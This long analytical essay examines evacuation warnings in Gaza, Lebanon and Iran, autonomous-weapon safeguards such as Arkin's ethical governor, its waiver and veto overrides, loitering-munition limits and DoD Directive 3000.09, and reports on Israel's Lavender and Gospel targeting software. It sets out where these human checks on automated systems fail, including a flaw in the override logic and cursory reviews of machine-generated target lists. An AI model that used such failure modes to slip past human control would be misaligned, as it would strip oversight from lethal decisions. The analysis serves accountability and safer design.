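In its 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group, Israel dropped leaflets telling people in southern Lebanon to move north. Leaflets need no electricity or telephone, but they give everyone the same message and nobody can correct them after they land.

By the Gaza war of 2008–09, Israel was also phoning residents, using recorded messages or live callers. A live caller can name a specific building and take questions. Israel also began "roof-knocking", which meant dropping light munitions on a roof to make people leave before a larger bomb destroyed the building.

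After that war, the UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone. In 2009 the mission accepted that specific warnings had led some people to leave. It also found that many recorded calls and leaflets were too vague to be credible, and that Israel had told people to go to city centres it had already bombed. It concluded that roof-knocking did not work as a warning and was itself an attack on the people inside.

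The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent commission of inquiry* (2015) reached similar conclusions about the 2014 war in Gaza. Some residents had not recognised the small explosion as a warning, and others had too little time to get out. The commission thought the limits of these methods must have been clear to Israel early in the campaign, because its strikes were destroying buildings with occupants still inside.

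The law professor Laurie Blank criticised the commission's treatment of warnings, and *The Gaza Report's Treatment of Warnings* (2015), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, rejected her criticism. Whether a warning was reasonable when given does not depend on whether it worked. One failure does not make a method unreasonable, but a commander who has seen it fail for weeks has much less excuse for relying on it.

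Israel argues that it gives up surprise to protect civilians, while its enemies fire from populated areas without warning. A roof-knock can also persuade people who have ignored a call to leave. That argument is reasonable when a call comes first and the occupants have time to react, but weak when the first sign of danger is an explosion overhead, since people may shelter indoors instead.

On 13 October 2023, Israel told more than a million people in northern Gaza to move south within 24 hours. Under international pressure to be more precise, it introduced a map on 1 December that divided Gaza into numbered blocks. Leaflets carried a QR code that people could scan with a phone to find their block on the map. *Israel struck some areas it directed civilians to in Gaza*, a CNN analysis by Tacchi, counted 623 blocks and traced the map to a reconstruction plan from the 1970s.

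Israel's lawyers presented this system to the International Court of Justice in January 2024, in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. They argued that it allowed the temporary evacuation of small areas instead of whole regions. In principle this was an improvement, since a family that only has to cross a few streets is more likely to leave, and to return, than one told to abandon half the territory.

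### Errors in the published maps

BBC journalists collected the Israeli military's posts and leaflets from 1 December onwards and grouped them into 26 separate warnings. They found errors or inconsistencies in 17 of them, or 65%. Some warnings had several faults:

- 12 listed areas in the text that the map did not highlight;
- 9 highlighted areas on the map that the text did not list;
- 10 had evacuation zones that cut blocks in two;
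- 7 had arrows that were meant to point to safety but pointed to areas also under evacuation.

The warning that Israel's lawyers showed the court was among them. Its text listed blocks 55 and 99, but its map left them unshaded.

The military replied that the text was clear enough and that the arrows obviously showed only a general direction. This reply answers the first fault if readers know that the text takes priority. It does not address the nine warnings in which the map showed danger that the text left out, because a family following the text would have stayed. The BBC count covers only published posts and leaflets, and the telephone calls may have been clearer.

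Many people could not open the map. Human Rights Watch's *Empty Evacuation Orders in Gaza* (2023) noted that Israel was distributing QR codes while cutting Gaza's power and communications. One man sheltering in central Gaza found a warning only after borrowing a SIM card that connected to foreign networks. He then had to message his wife in Britain, who used the online map to identify his block, which the map in the warning cut in half.

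The military says it dropped 16 million leaflets, about eight for every resident. That number measures effort, not how many people learned what they needed to know. A family of 32 argued for two days over a leaflet because they could not find most of the neighbourhoods it named. Some went to the shelters it recommended, felt unsafe and came back. Satellite data later showed that the area they had fled to came under heavier attack in that period than the one they had left.

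Other investigations also raised doubts about whether the places people were told to go were safe. The BBC's *Strikes on south Gaza* found that three of the four strikes it examined had hit in or close to areas where Israel had told people to go. Tacchi found at least three more such places after the truce ended in December. The law does not forbid every attack on such an area, but each attack gives people a reason to ignore the next warning.

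The military says its warnings "saved countless civilian lives" and that its data on people's movements showed many had heeded the warnings. The claim about lives saved is plausible, because hundreds of thousands of people left areas that heavy fighting then destroyed. But nobody has published a comparison of deaths in similar strikes with and without warning, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

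### Knowing who has left

Before attacking a warned area, a commander has to find out whether it is empty. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the system Israel used for this in Gaza. The system tracked more than a million mobile phones, close to the total number of subscriptions in the territory, and coloured each of 620 blocks on a map by how far it had emptied. Officers told journalists that the results influenced what forces could do in a block and which weapons they used.

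The system estimated a phone's position from the cell towers it could reach, a method too imprecise to show who was in a particular building. The power cuts added a more dangerous error, because a phone with a flat battery looked the same in the data as a phone whose owner had left.

Suppose 1,000 people live in a block and have 500 working phones. After a warning, 400 people leave with 200 of the phones. The remaining 600 have 300 phones, but 200 run out of power. The system now detects 100 phones, a fifth of the original number. A planner who reduced the population estimate in proportion would expect 200 people in the block, and a casualty estimate based on that figure would be a third of what it should be.

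A blackout that keeps people from seeing a warning also removes them from the phone-based count of those who stayed. The Israeli military may correct for offline phones, but Human Rights Watch received no answer to the detailed questions it sent the military in May 2024.

That month, Human Rights Watch also found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of Israel's evacuation website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. The organisation could not confirm how the military used them, but they would be a poor guide to how many people were in each block, because the war had displaced almost everyone. A block in the south might hold several times its former population, and one in the north might be nearly empty.

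Telephone warnings also depend on current records. The caller needs phone numbers for the people now in the building, and a list of registered addresses will miss families who have taken refuge there.

### Lebanon: minutes or hours

Amnesty International's *Lebanon/Israel* (2024) compared the times of Israeli warnings in Beirut with local reports of the strikes that followed. The table adds two later cases, Baalbek (DW) and Kfar Hatta (Los Angeles Times, *With mass evacuation warnings, Israel upends lives and reshapes south Lebanon*, 2026).

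| Place and date | Warning | First reported strike | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Laylaki, Beirut, 27–28 September 2024 | 23:06 | 00:36 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Al-Hadath, Beirut, 28 September 2024 | 03:00 | 05:47 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Southern suburbs of Beirut, 30 September 2024 | Not given | Not given | 30 minutes |
| Burj al-Barajneh, Beirut, 3 October 2024 | 22:51 | Soon after | A few minutes |
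| Baalbek, 30 October 2024 | Morning | Same day | About 4 hours |
| Kfar Hatta, 4–5 April 2026 | 23:29 | About 03:00 | About 3 hours 30 minutes |

Residents of Baalbek, a city of at least 80,000 people, had four hours to leave. Most of that day's strikes hit outside the evacuation zone on Israel's map, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by DW.

The time of day a warning arrives matters as much as the length of notice it gives. During one night of warnings on social media, young men in Beirut fired guns into the air to wake their neighbours. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the 2026 war Israel posted 132 online alerts between 2 March and late April, and that 26 of its urgent warnings came between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m.

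One of these warnings was for Kfar Hatta. Rola Nahleh and her four-year-old daughter had taken refuge there after an earlier warning emptied their own village. She and her husband, who was in another city, agreed by phone that she should wait for daylight instead of joining the crowds on the road. Two missiles hit the apartment at about 3 a.m. and killed her, her daughter and four other relatives. Three and a half hours may be enough time to evacuate one street, but elsewhere in southern Lebanon a family had spent 18 hours in traffic to reach a shelter.

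The maps could also mislead people about how far to go. In al-Laylaki, Israel told people to move 500 metres from a marked building, but the circle on its map had a radius of only about 135 metres, so it covered about 7% of the area people were told to leave. Amnesty International counted 30 buildings inside the circle and 500 in the full area. A resident who relied on the map could have stopped after 150 metres, still well within the danger zone.

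Even a direct call may not convince people. The man whose family spent 18 hours on the road first thought the call he received was a prank or a burglar's trick, because it came from a German number. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that Israel often uses foreign numbers because the two countries do not allow calls between them.

Warnings have also grown broader. On 9 June 2026, Israel told all of Tyre to evacuate for the first time, according to Space War's *Residents of Lebanon's Tyre flee after Israel evacuation warning*. Critics argue that open-ended warnings over whole regions are a means of forced displacement, especially as Israel has said it will keep people out of a border zone until it has removed the threat from Hezbollah. Gillard rejects the idea that a warning in itself displaces people, because its purpose is protective, but says people must be able to return once it is safe.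 Her distinction seems right, and it means a warning's purpose is better judged by what happens after the fighting.

### Iran: warnings during a blackout

In June 2025, Israel began posting evacuation warnings for Iranians in Persian. One zone in Tehran covered about 30 square kilometres and was home to several hundred thousand people, according to Iran International. Amnesty, quoted in The National (2025), called the warnings "overly broad" and ineffective. An Israeli security source said that evacuating people from Tehran was also meant to pressure the Iranian government (Benson, 2025, *‘Your Life is at Risk’*). If so, the military had a reason to make the zone larger than civilian safety required.

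MPR News' *Iran's internet blackout leaves public in dark* (2025) reported that, a week into that war, Iranians had spent nearly half of it in a near-total communications blackout. The Iranian authorities again imposed a blackout in 2026. Internet traffic fell by 98% on 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli strikes, according to Human Rights Watch. *Civilian Safety and State Priorities in Iran During the February 2026 War* (2026), by the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh, found that Israeli notices often did not reach the people they concerned. Iran had no working sirens or shelters to make up for this.

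An Israeli warning in March was detailed but could achieve little because it was posted on X, which most people in Tehran's Evin district could not open during an internet blackout. It named the district's broadcasting compound, included a map and said the attack would come "in the coming hours", according to Kurdistan24's *Israel Orders Evacuations in Tehran's Evin District and South Lebanon*. Iran's government bears much of the blame for the blackout, but Israel still had to consider whether its warning would arrive, since the blackout was public knowledge and radio broadcasts do not need the internet.

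### When surprise rules out a warning

The written duty to warn before a bombardment has included an exception for surprise from the start. Under the Lieber Code, issued to United States troops in 1863, commanders were to give warning when they could, but "surprise may be a necessity". The Hague Regulations of 1907 allowed an exception only "in cases of assault". By 1971, most of the experts the ICRC consulted thought the duty had fallen into disuse. The 1977 Protocol revived it with a broader exception, "unless circumstances do not permit", which the treaties on mines and cultural property also use.

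The military argument against warning is strong for targets that can move. A commander can leave a house within a minute of hearing a warning, and a crew can drive a missile launcher away within ten minutes. A warning also lets defenders prepare to shoot down the aircraft or bring civilians to the site to deter the attack. An army that always had to warn could rarely attack such targets near civilians, and its enemies would have more reason to hide among civilians.

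The objection to waiving warnings to preserve surprise is that almost every attack benefits from surprise, and the attacker decides when it is necessary, usually on secret evidence. On 8 April 2026, Israel struck about a hundred targets in Lebanon in rapid succession without warning, killing more than 350 people, over 100 of them women and children. The Israeli military told the Los Angeles Times that it had expected to find Hezbollah members at "many of the sites". In late April, it was still unclear how many of the dead belonged to the group.

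The military said it gave warnings at "many" of the sites but did not explain why it gave none at the others. If it could justify this by arguing that a warning at one site would have alerted fighters at the rest, an attacker could avoid the duty to warn altogether by combining enough targets into one operation. One of the sites was a mosque where displaced families living in the school next door took showers. The blast knocked a 14-year-old boy unconscious and badly wounded his leg.

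A vague warning is a possible compromise. According to DW, the US military holds that warnings need not be specific if details would harm the mission. Leaving out details preserves surprise but deprives civilians of the information they need most, and a general notice to leave a city is hard to keep obeying for weeks.

It would be better to apply the exception to each target separately, by asking what the enemy could do with an hour's notice. An enemy commander could escape, but a tunnel or an office block will still be there. Israel has warned people before destroying buildings, which shows that an army can often give notice of strikes on fixed targets and still destroy them. Requiring commanders to record why they gave no warning would let investigators check their reasons later. Where surprise is necessary, the casualty estimate has to assume that everyone is still at home.

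## Limits and overrides designed for autonomous weapons, 2007–2023

An autonomous weapon may reach its target hours after anyone last gave it an instruction. By then nobody can send a warning or recalculate the casualty estimate, so the safeguards have to be in the weapon or in the limits people set before launch.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software that would check each attack against the laws of war. Manufacturers have mostly relied on simpler limits, such as a restricted search area. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets rules for testing, approving and operating autonomous weapons.

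### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim of Arkin's project as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. He set out the theory and design in a 2007 technical report, and his group tested a prototype on a simulated drone.

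The central component, the ethical governor, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release the weapon. It works from a list of prohibitions and obligations. Most prohibitions come from the laws of war and apply to every mission. The obligations come from the rules of engagement for a particular mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in a certain zone.

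Once a person has authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it, the software goes through these steps for each proposed attack:

1. It compares the certainty of the target's identification with a threshold set before the mission. Below the threshold, the drone may not fire, though it can move to get a better view.
2. It tests every prohibition. If the attack would breach even one, the software blocks it and reports which rule applied.
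3. It looks for at least one obligation that covers the target. If there is none, the drone does not fire.
4. It takes the most effective weapon available and tests the positions from which that weapon could destroy the target. It discards any position that would breach a prohibition and picks the one with the least expected harm.
5. If that harm is still too high for the importance of the target, it repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, there is no attack.

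The third step is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them. Arkin's drone may not shoot at a lawful target that its orders don't mention, although a soldier may. This is a sensible default for a machine because a gap in its orders leads to inaction.

The last two steps protect civilians less than they appear to, because the software looks for the least harmful position for one weapon at a time, starting with the most destructive, and stops at the first acceptable result. In one simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The drone carried 500-pound bombs, with an assumed 90% chance of success, and Hellfire missiles, with an assumed 20% chance. The software found a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. A Hellfire might have spared the taxi too, since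 its assumed danger radius for civilians was 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but the software stopped before evaluating it.

A commander might still prefer the bomb, since several Hellfires could fail to stop the convoy. Choosing between them is a proportionality judgement, which the prototype makes using a table of five levels of military importance. The table allows no harm to civilians at the lowest level and "high" harm at the highest. Arkin's group invented these values for the demonstration. In a real system, somebody would have to set them in advance, without knowing who was in the taxi.

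### The cemetery and the outdated map

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) bases another scenario on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside a zone where it may attack. One rule prohibits attacking an identified target close to a cultural landmark. The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the software blocks the attack.

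The result depends on whether the software has a record of the cemetery. In a hypothetical variation, the map is several years old and shows the cemetery as an empty field. The table is based on the assumption that the software has no other source of landmark information and treats a missing entry as "no landmark", which seems to be how the prototype would work.

| Check | Current map | Outdated map |
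|---|---|---|
| Has the drone identified enemy fighters? | Yes | Yes |
| Are they inside the permitted zone? | Yes | Yes |
| Are they close to a cultural landmark? | Yes | No, because the map has no entry |
| Would the attack breach a prohibition? | Yes | No |
| Does an obligation cover the target? | Not checked | Yes |
| Result | The software blocks the attack | The software starts choosing a weapon |

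In the second case, every rule is correct and the software applies them all properly. It then uses the same map to pick the position that does the least damage to the surroundings. An operator might notice the graves and stop the attack, but only by looking at the drone's camera feed instead of the software's explanation.

A safer rule would distinguish "no landmark" from "no information". The software could block an attack unless an entry confirmed that somebody had checked the area within, for example, the past 30 days. The rule would also block many lawful attacks in poorly mapped areas, which may be why a designer would avoid it. But commanders who wanted to use the weapon would at least have to keep the map current.

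### How the overrides work

Arkin and colleagues let people reverse the software's decision in either direction. The table gives the four possible cases.

| Software's decision | Operator's action | Result | Who must authorise it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | No attack | Nobody | Report of the rule that blocked it |
| Do not fire | Waiver | The weapon can fire | Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior | Log entry sent to higher authorities and to legal authorities, both military and international |
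| Fire | None | Attack | Nobody beyond the original mission approval | Status report |
| Fire | Veto | No attack | The operator alone | No separate report specified |

The veto works like an emergency stop. The operator can use it immediately, without first reading an explanation.

The waiver is deliberately slow. The operator sees each rule the attack would break, with an explanation and any relevant expert opinion, and must tick the rules off one by one. Two authorised people must each send a coded message, in the right order, and neither message may come from the drone. Before the weapon fires, the operator must confirm again after a final warning. The paper treats the drone from then on as an extension of the people who overrode it, and they accept full responsibility.

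Requiring two people for an override protects against one who is reckless or angry. It protects less against a false record, because the operator and the superior probably both believe it. Lawyers cannot catch the error before the override takes effect, because they receive the report only afterward. Arkin's group expects operators to be more careful if they know a report will be sent. This is plausible for an operator who suspects the attack is illegal, but not for one who is sure it is lawful.

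There is also a flaw in the logic used to combine the two decisions. The paper uses an "exclusive or", which means that the override reverses whatever the software has decided:

weapon can fire = software permits firing XOR operator overrides

Suppose the software permits an attack and the operator vetoes it. The weapon cannot fire. A moment later the target moves next to a hospital, so the software changes its own decision to "do not fire". If the override is still switched on, it now reverses that decision, and the veto has become a waiver. The authors describe separate procedures for the two overrides, so a finished system would probably prevent this. A safer formula would keep the commands apart:

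weapon can fire = (software permits firing OR two people have approved a waiver) AND nobody has vetoed

Arkin's group itself had doubts about the waiver. It drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may break the laws of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe" and must bear the guilt if they do. The group also wrote that it may be wise to leave the waiver out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

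A targeting system without an override would be the better design in most cases. If the software blocks an attack because its map still shows a hospital that closed years ago, people can correct the map, which also leaves a record. If the hospital is open and protected, nobody has the authority to waive the law. The difficult case is a unit under fire with no time to correct the map, but it could call on an ordinary weapon instead.

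In a survey Arkin reported to the Army, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The sample was far from representative, since the typical respondent was a well-educated Western man in his 20s or 30s who liked robots. Even so, 56% of respondents objected to an autonomous robot taking human life.

### Perception, judgement and responsibility

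The most practical objection is that the governor's design assumes the target has already been recognised, which is the hardest part of the problem. The prototype received targets already identified, each with a certainty score, and Arkin's group acknowledged that this was a major assumption. The score is useful only if it is accurate, because a wrong identification scored at 95% certainty passes the governor's test.

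Arkin replies that autonomous weapons should be judged against human performance. He does not expect a machine ever to behave perfectly on the battlefield, but argues that war puts soldiers under pressures no human was designed for, and that well-designed weapons could save civilian lives. His group also points out that a robot does not need to shoot in self-defence, so it can take risks to protect civilians that few soldiers would accept.

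The self-defence argument is strong for some errors. The captain of the Vincennes fired on an airliner partly because he feared losing his ship if he waited, and an uncrewed vessel could have waited longer. But the bomber crew that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was not acting out of fear, and a machine given the same coordinates would have bombed the same building.

Critics also doubt that rules can replace judgement. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one complex enough that, even when it is working perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. Arkin responds by avoiding that kind of complexity in the governor. Its rules are written out so that people can inspect them, and they do not change during a mission. People also choose the mission, so in Arkin's view a human is still in the loop "at the highest level".

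This answers only part of the objection. People can read the rule that protects cemeteries, but applying it depends on software that recognises fighters and gravestones, and that software is likely to be a trained model whose workings are much harder to inspect. Clear rules do not help much if nobody can predict how the model will classify a person or object.

The dispute over responsibility goes back at least to 2001, when the social scientist Perri 6 pointed out how hard it would be to blame any one programmer, designer, soldier, commander or politician for a war crime by an autonomous machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias then argued that operators can no longer predict what machines that learn will do, so they lack the control that would justify blaming them. In 2006 Sparrow argued that somebody must be answerable for a war crime, and that it would be unfair to blame a commander for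 what a fully autonomous robot does. Peter Asaro also feared that nobody would be clearly responsible.

Arkin and colleagues designed a "responsibility advisor", a program the operator must complete before a mission. It checks the operator's identity and training date, and displays each obligation and any prohibition that has changed since the training. Operators must accept each item and type their name at the end. In the published trial, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the right rules. The trial did not test whether real operators would make better decisions or just click through the screens.

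A signature shows who accepted responsibility but gives that person no more control. In the example with the outdated map, the operator approved a correct set of rules and was not careless. The paper also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules and translate them into code, but it does not mention the people who maintain the map, who made the error in this example.

None of this work produced a weapon ready for use. The 2007 report described its steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision", in a passage Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Arkin told the Communications of the ACM that the work had been a "hard sell", and the magazine could not say whether or when the Pentagon would use it.

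### Weapons that only refuse

In 2018 two Australian researchers, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, proposed "minimally-just" AI, a more modest design than Arkin's. People would still choose the target and order the attack. The weapon's software would only look for signs that the target is protected, such as a red cross on a roof or a person surrendering, and abort the attack if it found one.

The weapon can then block an attack but cannot choose a target. It does not have to weigh military importance against civilian lives, and if it misses a symbol, civilians are no worse off than with an ordinary missile, as long as the crew is equally careful. But a crew that expects the missile to catch mistakes might check less thoroughly.

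An enemy could also paint red crosses on ammunition stores. Misusing the emblem is illegal, but a commander who expected it would want a way to switch the software off, which would reintroduce the waiver.

The main limitation is that few civilian buildings carry a recognised symbol. If one in five buildings hit by mistake has one, and the software detects it nine times out of ten, the weapon prevents 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the mistakes. Neither the Chinese embassy in Belgrade nor the hospital in Kunduz had a symbol easy to see from above when it was attacked. A weapon that also carried the no-strike list might have spared the hospital, but not the embassy, because the list had the wrong address for the embassy.

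Despite these weaknesses, the proposal looks more useful than the governor because a military can add it to existing guided weapons without giving them any new authority to attack.

### Search areas, time limits and abort links

Most automated weapons in use have no moral reasoning software. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes how guided munitions that complete an attack on their own after launch have been in service for decades. The safeguards on these munitions are physical and operational limits.

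The Israeli Harpy, a well-documented example of an autonomous weapon, is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area, detects enemy air-defence radar and dives into the source. The crew that launches it knows roughly where radars may be but does not choose a particular one. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, says the Harpy can fly for about two and a half hours and cover about 500 kilometres.

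| Limit | How it works on Harpy | Does it work without communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | The crew programs the area before launch | Yes, provided the drone can still navigate |
| Time limit | The flight ends when the fuel runs out, or earlier if programmed | Yes |
| Target type | The sensor responds to radar signals on a stored list | Yes |
| Abort link | The original Harpy has none; operators of its successor, Harop, can call off an attack | No |
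| Self-destruction | The drone destroys itself if it finds no radar | Yes, if the mechanism works |

Of these limits, only the abort link lets a person respond to something new, such as a school bus parked beside the radar, but an enemy can disable it with a jammer. The other limits still work under jamming, though they rely on what people knew before launch.

Limiting the search area and flight time can therefore provide much of the protection for civilians. A circular search area with a 20-kilometre radius covers about 1,257 square kilometres, while one with a 5-kilometre radius covers about 79. If civilians are spread evenly, the smaller area exposes one-sixteenth as many people. A shorter flight gives civilians less time to move into the area after the planners last checked it.

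Harpy's limit on target type does not take location into account. Its sensor can distinguish an air-defence radar from a civilian one if the stored list is correct and the two emit different signals, but it cannot detect whether the radar is in a desert or on the roof of a hospital.

Designers also have to decide what the weapon should do when an abort link fails. It could continue the attack, circle until the link returns, or break off and destroy itself in a safe area. Breaking off protects civilians best, but an enemy could then defeat every such weapon with a jammer, which gives armed forces a strong reason to let the attack continue.

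### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) made many of these engineering choices Pentagon policy. The department replaced it in January 2023 with a revision of the same title. A defence official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense likewise reported that the new version, which grew from 15 pages to 24, added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

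That is broadly right, but several details changed.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | A timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators | Adds a geographic area and other operational limits |
| Operator controls | Clear ways to switch functions on and off; feedback on the system's status | The display should also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs |
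| Lost communication | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases and vehicles, but not if they target people | Adds protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment targets only |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot remove the legal review | States no exception for the legal review |

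Both versions require realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after software changes. The 2023 text also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, including for changes in its surroundings and data inputs that could cause failures. This provision comes closest to requiring current data, but it sets no maximum age for a map or target list. The Department of Defense also explains that minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, so the standard does not require the lowest possible risk.

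A weapon that cannot complete an attack within its time and area limits must stop or ask an operator for further input. If it has lost communication, it can only stop. The directive gives no figures for these limits, so a commander could in principle choose a very large area or a very long flight. Adding the area limit was still an improvement, because a weapon can travel a long way in a short time.

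The new display requirement addresses a problem that Patriot crews faced in 2003, when an order to ready the launchers allowed a system in automatic mode to fire. But the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have an abort link. Only one type, "operator-supervised" weapons, must let a person stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.

**Lost communication.** Dropping the 2012 rule from the 2023 text has a limited effect. Under the 2023 text, a drone that starts selecting its own targets when it loses its link would count as an autonomous weapon, so it would normally need senior review. A design that failed the 2012 rule would also have gone to senior review. The old wording was still useful because engineers could see directly from it what a semi-autonomous drone must not do when somebody jams it.

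Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check the design, the test plans or results, the legal review and the risks to people and objects that are not targets.

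Supervised defensive weapons are exempt if they protect against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption makes sense for a gun that shoots down missiles near a ship. But an airliner mistaken for a fighter would also look like an equipment target, so the exemption covers a kind of weapon with which misidentification has already killed people.

In cases of urgent military need, any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no expiry date for the waiver and does not require a report afterwards. The waiver does not cover the separate sections on testing and human judgement. It probably does not cover the legal review either, because another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry one out. Keeping the explicit exception for legal review from 2012 would have been clearer.

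### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to authorize each attack, although people often read it that way. It also sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without such authorization.

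A commander could exercise judgement before launch by choosing the weapon, restricting it to an empty stretch of desert for one hour, and giving it a list of enemy radars. That might well satisfy the directive even though nobody approves the attack on any particular radar. If someone had to approve each attack, the weapon would have to send back information about the radar and wait for an answer, so a weapon without a communications link could not attack at all.

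Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was ambiguous in the Defense Department's 2012 directive and that the 2023 revision missed the chance to clarify it. The Arms Control Association makes the same criticism. The argument for flexible wording is that a ship's crew facing a dozen missiles cannot approve each shot, while a planner attacking a building has time to examine the target.

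That justifies different standards for different weapons, but not the absence of any standard. The directive could have required a person to approve each attack except in listed situations, such as defence against incoming missiles. Instead, it lets the officials who review a weapon decide what is appropriate, and their reasons are rarely public.

The directive's scope is also limited. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense and not to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive also excludes mines, cyber operations and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A separate program that only recommends targets to analysts therefore seems to fall outside the directive, even if those recommendations lead to far more attacks than any autonomous weapon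 carries out.

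## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza and the evidence on human checking, 2023–2026

Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, is the best-documented case of an army using decision-support software to find large numbers of targets. By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said AI had helped select many of them. People approved the strikes, but accounts differ on how much they checked the targets first.

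### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical sites that may have a military use, while the Lavender system deals with people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describe Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026). They deny that either system selects targets, or that Lavender is a list of people to attack.

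On this account, an intelligence analyst examines the evidence behind a recommendation, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. IDF procedures also require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, describes a more automatic process. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked these people and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes.

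The two descriptions of the software are partly compatible, because a database can hold ratings. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972, the head of an Israeli military AI centre said that his staff ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and set the threshold for an attack. He also said that people make the final decision. The main disagreement is over what analysts did with a name after the software produced it. If an analyst accepts the name without examining the evidence, the commander receives it as that of a confirmed militant, and the software's recommendation in effect serves as the identification.

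### The claims about Lavender

The officers' claims do not all have the same support.

| Claim in +972 Magazine | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists |
| About 10% of the names were wrong | Several officers, citing an internal check | A listing alone cannot justify an attack |
| The human check took about 20 seconds | One senior officer, "B." | An analyst must examine each target independently |
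| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, one for each number | Each strike gets its own assessment |
| Strikes on some senior commanders could kill more than 100 civilians | Several officers | The IDF does not attack when expected harm is excessive |

The error rate came from a sample of several hundred names that intelligence staff checked by hand. About 90% of the people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas. According to the officers, the army then let them rely on the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

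Taking 10% of 37,000 (3,700) does not give a reliable count of the people Lavender marked by mistake, because the length of the list depended on the threshold, and the error rate may have too. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. In a hypothetical example, a list of 1,000 names contains 100 errors. Lowering the threshold adds 500 weaker matches, of which 200 are wrong. The list now has 300 errors in 1,500 names, so the error rate has doubled to 20%. A sample checked at the old threshold would not show this increase.

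The definition of a correct identification also matters. Affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza, is broader than membership of its military wing. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Other officers said the software sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name.

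The 20-second check could not have caught most of these errors. B. said he only confirmed that the target was a man, usually by listening to the voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. If a list of 1,000 names wrongly includes 90 men and ten women, the check removes only the women, and the error rate falls from 10% to about 9%. A longer check of the same kind would have done no better, because it would not have tested whether the man was a fighter. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when militants had given their phones to a son, a brother or somebody else, and the check would pass any man using such a phone.

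Some officers defended the arrangement. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept some mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the investigation, says in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that his sources include both whistleblowers and people who believe the army's actions were justified. Officers who defend a practice have little reason to exaggerate its faults, which makes their descriptions more credible.

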